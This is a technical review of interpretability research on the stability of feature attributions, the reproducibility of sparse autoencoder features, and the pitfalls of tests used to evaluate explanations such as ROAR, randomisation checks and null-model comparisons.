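In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) added new classification layers to pretrained language networks such as BERT. They trained each classifier twice, with different initial weights for the new layers, and compared attributions only for texts that both copies classified the same way. For each copy, they listed the quarter of a text's tokens with the highest attributions, then divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. In a text of 20 tokens, each list has five, so two lists that share four tokens have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. Random lists would have an overlap of about 0.14.

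They also compared a trained classifier with a version of itself whose classification layers had random weights. The table gives averages over four datasets and four language networks.

| Attribution method | Two trained copies | Trained classifier and version with random layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

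The copies' explanations agreed much more than they would by chance, but the list of top tokens was often different after retraining. With gradients, a trained classifier's explanations resembled those of its half-random version (right-hand column) as much as those of another trained copy. The half-random version kept the trained classifier's language network, so gradient scores probably depend more on that network than on what the new layers have learned. SHAP distinguished the two cases much better.

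These copies started from the same pretrained network, which limits how far they can diverge. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained image classifiers from scratch. For each picture, they computed the average heat map μ over 30 copies and the standard deviation σ of each pixel's score. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

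where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. If half of the copies give a pixel a score of 3 and the other half give it −1, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the ratio for that pixel is 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that the maps vary more between copies than the average map stands out from zero.

| Method (ResNet-18, photographs in ten classes) | Signal-to-noise ratio |
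|---|---|
| GradCAM, last layers | 2.36 |
| GradCAM, intermediate layers | 1.17 |
| LIME | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.39 |

The copies behind the gradient figure were all between 87.4% and 89.1% accurate, so differences in quality don't explain the variation. GradCAM's maps are coarse because it scores regions in a network's later layers instead of single pixels. This probably accounts for some of its advantage, since shifting a highlight by a few pixels changes a coarse map less. But maps can also differ over larger areas. For one picture of a golf ball, the area that a single copy highlighted had almost no overlap with the area highlighted in the average map. Woerl and colleagues picked such examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens.

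Deeper networks had noisier maps, and wider ones had cleaner maps. Linear classifiers had the cleanest, which fits the earlier result that linear models make the same predictions whatever the seed.

### Which source of randomness matters?

Researchers call a collection of models that perform about equally well on a task a Rashomon set. Leo Breiman brought the name into machine learning in 2001. It comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. If L(f) is the error of model f and L* is the lowest error of any model under consideration, the Rashomon set with tolerance ε contains every model with

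L(f) ≤ L* + ε.

If the best model is 96% accurate and ε is 0.01, the set includes every model that is at least 95% accurate. Nobody can list all such models for a neural network, so researchers train many copies and keep those that reach 95%.

Apicella and colleagues trained 100 copies of a network for each source of randomness and compared attributions within each set of 100. For each input, they compared only pairs of copies that predicted the same class, and measured the share of top features the two had in common. On tabular data, such as measurements of spoken letters, varying the initial weights generally gave lower overlap than varying the data order or the dropout. Varying everything at once gave about the same overlap as varying the initial weights alone. On pictures, the sources differed less.

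In a separate test, Woerl and colleagues found that fixing the initial weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio of gradients only from 0.69 to 0.83, so random choices during training also affect the gradients.

Apicella and colleagues used different architectures for pictures and tabular data, so it isn't clear why pictures behave differently. They suggest that accidental agreement is more likely when there are more features. But two random selections of 10% of the features share 10% of their members on average, however many features there are.

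Varying the initial weights often produced the smallest Rashomon sets on tabular data, yet the models in those sets disagreed the most, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they differ. On images, the overlap hardly changed as the tolerance grew from 0.001 to 0.03, so keeping only the most accurate copies would not have made their explanations agree.

### Same decisions from different kinds of model

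Switching to a different kind of model can change explanations more than retraining with a new seed does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP values between models that made the same decision, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Explanations agreed well between models of the same kind, but much less between tree-based and linear models. Explanations of neural networks also disagreed with those of both.

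For example, suppose an employer should hire only applicants with both a degree (x₁ = 1) and experience (x₂ = 1). In the applicant pool, 40% have a degree and, independently, 50% have experience. A tree can represent the correct rule exactly as x₁ × x₂. The closest linear model is −0.2 + 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂. If the employer hires everyone who scores above 0.5, the two models make the same decision about every possible applicant.

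Both models reject an applicant with a degree but no experience. The table gives the exact Shapley values for this applicant, with the average applicant as the baseline.

| Model | Score | Contribution of degree | Contribution of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0 | +0.15 | −0.35 |
| Linear | 0.3 | +0.30 | −0.20 |

Experience matters most in one model and the degree matters most in the other, and both calculations are correct. The explanations differ because Shapley values explain the score, and the models give different scores though they make the same decision. More data wouldn't help, because no linear model can represent the product of the two features. Thackshanaramana gives a theorem to this effect for data in which features interact.

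The empirical comparison between kinds of model is slightly less reliable than it looks. When the models had the same training data, every pair of the same kind had a correlation of exactly 1, which suggests that the paired models were practically identical. If so, their agreement is weak evidence of how much retrained models of one kind agree.

### Faithful, stable and complete

Equally good models can therefore rank two features in opposite orders. From this premise alone, *The Attribution Impossibility* derives that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties:

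- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j a higher attribution than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
- **Complete:** for every two features, the ranking puts one above the other. (For Bilodeau and colleagues, "complete" meant that the scores add up, which is a different requirement.)

To prove this, suppose model A gives the perimeter of a cell nucleus a higher attribution than its area, and an equally good model B does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say the perimeter above the area. If the ranking is stable, it also applies to model B. But a ranking that is faithful to B must put the area above the perimeter, which is a contradiction. Ranking the area higher instead contradicts model A in the same way.

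The proof doesn't need completeness under this strict definition of "faithful". Being faithful to model A requires one order of the two features and being faithful to model B requires the other, so a ranking that ties them is faithful to neither. If we relax the definition and ask only that the ranking never contradict a model, a tie is faithful to both. The proof still works, but it then needs all three properties.

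The theorem matters only to the extent that its premise holds, and there is good reason to expect it to hold for features that play interchangeable roles in the data. If perimeter and area are interchangeable, swapping the two inputs of a model that relies more on perimeter gives an equally accurate model that relies more on area. If training is also equally likely to produce either model, any fixed ranking of the two features will be wrong for half of the retrained copies.

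### How often rankings flip

Most of the measurements in *The Attribution Impossibility* come from XGBoost, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The table lists these results separately from those for neural networks. A pair of features counts as unstable in the table if their order flips more than 10% of the time.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Breast cancer data, 435 pairs of features | 37% of pairs unstable |
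| XGBoost | Same data, with the training and test sets fixed | 23% of pairs unstable |
| XGBoost | 77 public datasets | 68% had an unstable pair among their correlated features |
| Small neural networks | Breast cancer data, 435 pairs of features | 87% of pairs unstable |
| DistilBERT, a language network | Attention to neighbouring tokens, after fine-tuning with five seeds | 14.5% of pairs unstable |

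The 37% overestimates the effect of retraining, because each new seed also changed which patients were in the training and test sets. Fixing both sets reduced it to 23%. The 87% for neural networks has no such correction. It also relies on an approximate version of SHAP that samples at random, but the random sampling explains only a small part of the instability. When the network stayed fixed and only the sampling changed, 11% of the pairs were unstable, and a larger sample reduced this to 4%.

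The result for DistilBERT is much lower, perhaps because all five copies started from the same pretrained weights, as the text classifiers of Zafar and colleagues did. The DistilBERT result is based on attention instead of SHAP and covers only ten sentences, so it's a weak basis for a general comparison.

Retraining doesn't always change which of two correlated features ranks as more important. In the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed between XGBoost models 48% of the time. The average area and the average number of concave points on a nucleus's outline have a correlation of 0.82, but their order differed only 2% of the time because one is clearly more useful than the other. In real loan data with three correlated pairs, no pair had an unstable order.

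Where flips occur, they can change what people learn about decisions that affect them. In a simulation with 25 XGBoost models and five correlated kinds of income, 43.2% of rejected loan applicants would have received a different main reason for the rejection from another of the models.

### Averaging over copies

One remedy is to train many copies of the network and average their attributions. If the copies are independent, averaging divides the random variation by the square root of their number. In Woerl and colleagues' tests, averaging 30 networks would raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5, and averaging 50 by about 7. Every method would then have a ratio above 1.

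The number of copies needed to rank two features depends on how close they are. Let Δ be the true difference between their average attributions, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from copy to copy. With M copies, the standard deviation of the averaged difference is σ/√M. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, the average gives the wrong order less than 5% of the time when

M ≥ 2.71 σ² / Δ².

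For the largest perimeter and the largest area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so this takes about 120 models. Averages of 25 models still flipped 30% of the time. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports no flips for averages of 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so it probably compared one average with itself.

If two features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of copies can establish which one ranks higher. Their averages converge but are almost never exactly equal, so sorting them still gives an arbitrary order. A practical solution is to report a tie whenever the averaged difference is less than about twice its standard deviation.

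An explanation averaged over retrained copies may not describe any model in use. Suppose every training photograph of a dog has both floppy ears and a watermark, and every other photograph has neither. If half of the copies learn to rely only on the ears and half only on the watermark, the averaged explanation will credit both features, even though no copy uses both.

| | Score of ears | Score of watermark |
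|---|---|---|
| Copies that rely on ears | 1 | 0 |
| Copies that rely on the watermark | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average is a good way to find which features in the data can identify a dog, but no copy gives half its weight to each cue. A company that has deployed one of the watermark copies needs to know that it will miss dogs without a watermark, and the average doesn't show this.

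Averaging the Shapley values of all the retrained copies gives exactly the Shapley values of a different model, one that averages the copies' outputs. This is because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of the models' Shapley values. If a company deploys that model, the averaged explanation fits it. The match is no longer exact if the researcher averages the sizes of the scores and ignores their signs, as the method in *The Attribution Impossibility* does.

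Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the spread along with any averaged attribution. In the dog example, a score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would suggest that the copies rely on different cues, while 0.5 with no spread would mean that every copy uses both. The company can't tell from either number which kind of copy it has, so anyone debugging a deployed model still has to examine that model.

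### Retraining only the tool

Repeating the approximate SHAP calculation on a fixed network changed rather little. Retraining a sparse autoencoder on a fixed network can change much more.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder direction, which detects it in the activations, and a decoder direction, which the autoencoder adds when it rebuilds them. The order of the features is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one across the two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least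 0.7 each time.

Autoencoders trained with different random seeds on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, shared only 30% of their 131,000 features. On a much smaller Pythia model, autoencoders with about 33,000 features shared 42%. Across nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight autoencoders.

Some features without a partner were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite accurately when it would be active. A feature can therefore have a clear label and still not reappear after retraining. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also produce features with convincing labels.

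These results also affect comparisons between retrained networks. Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two copies of a network and finds that 30% of the features match. The copies may differ, but two autoencoders trained on the same copy might not match any better, so the researcher needs to check this before drawing a conclusion about the networks.

### What the unstable features do

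Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if one of that autoencoder's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the model and dictionary were smaller and they compared only decoder directions.

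Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the reconstruction damaged it far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. It also did far more damage to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), but removing four times as many more than made up for this. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions of them contained the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

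The proportion of unstable features depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. The types in this table differ in how they keep most features inactive.

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
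| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the most active features for each token. They reconstruct the activations best but are the least reproducible. Paulo and Belrose had also found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones. More training improves stability only up to a point, since about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

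Unstable features may still reflect something real about the network. Suppose one autoencoder finds three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another finds

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

The highest cosine similarity between a direction from one run and a direction from the other is 0.67, so no feature counts as shared. But both sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space, so each can rebuild any point in it if negative coefficients are allowed.

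Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable features described another run's unstable features almost as well as that other run's own main directions did. This is better evidence than overlap alone, because spaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance.

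They also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but recovered the 20 in the plane only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small space is enough to make them unstable, although some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

To make autoencoder features more stable, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several autoencoder training runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Its features still describe one particular network, unlike attributions averaged over retrained networks.

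### Larger dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matching features between seeds fell as the dictionary grew. If a network had a fixed list of features, one might expect the share to rise, because larger dictionaries would come closer to the full list. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model uses.

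Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a fixed list of features. They assume that every activation is a combination of a few "atomic" features, and prove that under suitable conditions larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features.

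This is compatible with a falling share of matches, because a stable set of features can persist while the dictionary grows to include rarer ones that vary from run to run. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, which is only 2% of a dictionary of 131,072. In both this study and that of Gerasimov and colleagues, more common features were more reproducible.

The theory also suggests why some features disappear as a dictionary grows. A small dictionary may have room for only one feature for pets. A medium one may replace it with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so that no single feature covers all pets. A large one has room for "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. Peng and colleagues saw the general feature for words beginning with "a" fade at medium sizes and then return. However, it no longer faded when they allowed more features to be active at once in the smaller dictionaries,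 so dictionary size wasn't the only cause.

Changing the training data left between 26% and 59% of the features shared, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance. These experiments varied the size and the data but did not measure the effect of the seed, and the strongest evidence against a fixed list comes from changing the seed. The proof also assumes that atomic features exist. If they do, we would expect a core of features to persist, but a core could also persist because autoencoders of every size tend to learn the same common patterns in the data.

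## What can be tested when no reference explanation exists?

An explanation that stays the same after retraining can still be wrong. A method that traced the outlines in a picture would produce the same heat map for every copy of a network without describing any of them. So researchers also change the picture, the weights or the training labels, and check whether the output or the explanation changes as it should.

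### Deleting and inserting features

If a heat map ranks pixels correctly, replacing the highest-ranked ones should quickly lower the network's output for the class. In a deletion test, the researcher replaces these pixels a few at a time with a baseline, such as plain grey, and records the output at each step. A lower average output means a better score for the map. An insertion test starts from a picture containing only the baseline and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher average is better.

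Both tests use pictures unlike those the network was trained on. If parts of a dog photograph are greyed out, the network's output for "dog" may fall because the grey patches hide evidence of a dog, or because the network has never seen such patches. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this unfamiliarity matters. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the information, which the original network couldn't use.

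Their solution was to remove pixels and retrain, a procedure known as ROAR:

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed share of each picture's pixels, starting with the highest-ranked.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall means a better score.

On three photo datasets, removing the pixels chosen by gradients or Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad was no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better.

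### What retraining changes

Retraining makes the altered pictures similar to the network's training data, but the researcher is then testing a different network from the one the heat map explains. Suppose every dog in the training photographs has floppy ears and a watermark, and the original network relies only on the watermark, so a correct explanation ranks the watermark first. After the researcher deletes all the watermarks and retrains, the new network learns to use the ears and is as accurate as before, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, and they recommend testing several levels of removal.

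Hooker and colleagues' own check on artificial data shows the same shift. Only four of 16 features carried information about the label, but one source of noise affected all 16. They tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted these features, so the bad ranking looked good. When they retrained, accuracy held until they reached the informative features. They count this as a success for ROAR. But a linear model can use uninformative features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, in which case the original model does depend on them. ROAR correctly identifies which features carry information about the label, but these may not be the only features the original model uses.

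*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a small example in which a method's score doesn't match how accurately it describes the model. The data has two features. The label always equals the first, and the second is a coin flip. A method that reports whichever feature a model relies on will sometimes name the second. It then loses points, because the label is still perfectly predictable without the coin flip. A method that always names the first feature, without looking at the model, gets the best possible score.

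The shape of the deleted area matters too. Song and colleagues retrained networks on bird photographs after removing either scattered pixels or one rectangle, both chosen at random without using any information about a network.

| Share of the picture removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't infer a missing head. Blurring a heat map can't add information about the network, but it makes the deleted areas more compact, and it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Compactness may also explain some of the success of the two SmoothGrad variants, which tended to remove whole objects, as Hooker and colleagues noticed.

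### The baseline can decide the winner

The deletion test needs a baseline, as many attribution methods do. *Back to the Baseline* compared more than 15 methods on the same image classifier and found that their ranking in the test depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels.

Even linear models have this problem. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the gradient ranks x₁ first because 2 is more than 1, but gradient times input ranks x₂ first because 5 is more than 2. The table shows how much the output changes when we "delete" each feature in two different ways.

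| Way of deleting a feature | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to 0 | 2 | 5 | Gradient times input |
| Add random noise averaging 0.5 | 1 on average | 0.5 on average | Gradient |

*Back to the Baseline* proves a general version of this for linear models. With zero as the baseline, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are among the methods with the best possible deletion score. When noise is added instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad score best. The choice of baseline therefore partly determines which methods score best.

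Insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion across 11 baselines, but the stability came from a flaw in the score, which favored methods that quickly made the picture look normal, whatever the baseline was. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the pictures were still far from anything in the training data, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal pictures.

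A good baseline removes information while keeping the picture realistic, but none of the usual baselines did both well. Classifiers even assigned confident labels to pictures that contained only the baseline. The paper proposes generating a picture that produces little or no activation in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off between the two goals, but it is still one way to define "absent" information.

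### Three criteria for a fair test

Some researchers would rather avoid artificial inputs altogether. Rawal and colleagues use three criteria for evaluating explanations, which they first set out in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025):

- Local contextualisation: the test must allow different explanations for different inputs.
- Model relativism: it must allow different explanations for different models, even if the models make similar predictions.
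- On-manifold evaluation: its result must not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

Scoring every explanation against one fixed list of important features violates the first two criteria. Perturbation tests violate the third, which leaves them open to deception. Suppose a lender's model discriminates by race for real applicants but follows a harmless rule whenever an input looks artificial. LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial inputs, so their explanations can show the harmless rule instead of the discrimination. A perturbation test that uses similar inputs will then confirm the misleading explanation.

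Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a test that uses only real data. For each applicant, it takes the few features the explanation ranks highest and finds the other applicants most similar in those features. It then predicts the model's decision from the decisions the model made about these neighbours. An explanation scores well if these predictions are usually right. AXE detected the disguised discrimination in all of their experiments.

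But features can predict a model's output without affecting it. If every photograph has both floppy ears and a watermark or neither, ears alone perfectly predict the output of a watermark detector. AXE would give the false explanation "ears" the highest score. This follows from the third criterion, under which two models that treat all realistic inputs alike should get the same explanation. Someone who wants to know how the network will treat a floppy-eared dog without a watermark has to test it on an input that the criterion excludes.

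### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a heat map depends on what the network has learned. The tests alter the network but not the pictures. The researchers had noticed that an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without a trained network, produced images much like some popular heat maps.

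The parameter randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputes the heat map after each step. If the map barely changes, it can't help debug the network. The label randomisation test compares the network's heat maps with those of a second network trained on the same pictures with shuffled labels. The second network memorises the training pictures but does no better than guessing on new ones, so a map that explains how pictures relate to labels should look different for the two networks.

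Gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps because the method multiplies by the input, but randomizing the weights scrambled the positive and negative scores. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the randomized network's map for the original.

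Many researchers went on to use parameter randomisation to rank methods, with the method whose maps change most at the top. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that this can put methods in the wrong order. The usual measure of similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, A and B, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

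where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, C is 0.01 and the covariance is 0.8, the factor is 0.80. For two maps of pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is 0.005. Random noise therefore gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

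A faithful map should also stay partly the same when the later layers are randomised. If the early layers of a network discard the blue sky behind a dog, no later layer can use it, whatever its weights, so the sky should score zero before and after randomisation. In networks with residual connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may change the output only slightly.

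Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation beat gradients and Integrated Gradients in a test that covered parts of the picture with blurred patches. This conflict alone doesn't show which test is wrong, since covering parts of a picture has the problems described above. The result for noise is more damaging, because a random map is useless by any standard. Even so, their argument is no reason to accept a map that stays the same when every layer is random. The randomisation test detects that failure well, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that avoid it.

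### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it had not corrected for the number of tests it ran. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and if a researcher tests 1,000 of them at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will pass by chance.

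*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with the language network BERT, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, searched each layer's activations for directions that correlated with whether a review was positive, and found some. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also did better than guessing, even though the network had learned nothing about films or language.

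Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations but doesn't fix the problem with probes, because random layers preserve some information about the words in a sentence, and words such as "awful" reveal a lot about a review. The paper therefore recommends comparing results with a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. The choice of null model depends on what is being tested.

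| Null model | What a clear difference from it suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training contributed to the finding |
| Word vectors kept, later layers random | The later layers add something to the word vectors |
| One block of layers random | That block matters |
| Activations randomly rotated | The finding depends on particular axes |
| Partly trained network | The finding arose later in training |

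The test itself is simple. The researcher applies the same method to B null models and counts how many score at least as well as the real network. If the count is m, then

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05.

The paper applied this to three probing tasks. For film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised versions. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised versions. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's representations of their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced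 this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones.

These probes can't distinguish what BERT's layers have computed from what was already in the words, but that doesn't mean the layers lack information about sentiment. Sufficiently flexible maps have the same problem, since they can match an algorithm to a random network, as described earlier.

### Readable features in random networks

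In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model then described a sample of the features from each autoencoder. To score each description, they gave the language model texts with certain words marked and asked it to judge from the description whether those words activated the feature.

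The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. They fell to about chance in a control where every occurrence of a word received a new random vector. This suggests that random networks score well because they turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog" although the network has learned nothing about dogs. The description "responds to the word dog" is then correct, but it isn't evidence of something the network learned.

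However, features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, while most features in random networks remained tied to one or a few words at every layer. Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring this kind of abstractness, though they note that variety of words is only a rough measure of it.

Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder and keep the trained network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions. The first used fixed random directions to detect features, and the second used fixed random directions to rebuild the activations. In the third, the rebuilding directions could change, but they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table compares the reported scores for these versions with those for ordinary autoencoders.

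| Measure | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If these measures tracked whether an autoencoder had found the network's real features, ordinary autoencoders should have scored much higher. However, the third version is less random than it sounds, because it still has a lot of room to learn. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to that feature. The comparison is a strong reason to distrust the measures, but it doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing.

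### Testing the tests

All these comparisons need a score, and the score may be faulty. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 scores for short descriptions of what activates a neuron. Their example uses six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron responds to pets, so it is active for the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
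|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. Only the overlap singles out "pet". The score in the second column doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", yet researchers use it whenever they show people the pictures that activate a neuron most and ask whether a description fits. The score in the third column doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog".

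Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests that work for any score. Both tests start with the best available description of a neuron and a list of the inputs that fit it. The Missing Labels test removes a random half of the inputs from the list to imitate a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, to imitate a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons, both in real networks and in simulations.

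Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score, and the area under the precision–recall curve. The last two combine the second and third columns of the table. Most of the other scores failed because neurons are often active for very few inputs. Suppose a neuron responds to one picture in 10,000. Doubling the list of pictures that fit the description adds one mistake per 10,000 pictures, so the share classified correctly falls only from 100% to 99.99%.

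Correlation also fails if researchers compute it on a sample in which half the inputs are among those that activate the neuron most, a common shortcut for language models. Such a sample contains too few ordinary inputs to reveal when a description is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both but is sensitive to a neuron's average activation, which is unrelated to whether the description is right. The tests also cover only what activates a neuron, and even a perfect description of that doesn't show whether the neuron affects the output.

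### A method that passes and is still wrong

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that claims about networks should be specific enough for an experiment to refute them. Such experiments can use deletion, randomisation or null models. But passing one of these tests rules out only one kind of error, and GradCAM shows that a pass can be very weak evidence for an explanation.

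GradCAM passed both tests by Adebayo and colleagues, but it can still highlight parts of a picture that have no effect on the network's output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by building an image classifier that can't use the bottom of a picture. They set to zero the weights that connect the lower part of the last convolutional layer to the rest of the network, so nothing in the bottom 24% of the picture can affect the output. The right class was still among the classifier's top five predictions 87% of the time. They then made pictures with one object in the part the classifier can use and another of the same class in the bottom strip. GradCAM and most related methods highlighted parts of that strip.

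Suppose a convolutional layer detects one dog in the top half of a picture and another in the bottom half, so its activations are (1, 1). The network's output is 1 × top + 0 × bottom. GradCAM averages the gradient over the whole layer, (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and multiplies every activation by that average. Both halves therefore score 0.5, although the bottom half does not affect the output.

| | Activation | Gradient | GradCAM | Activation times its own gradient |
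|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bottom half | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

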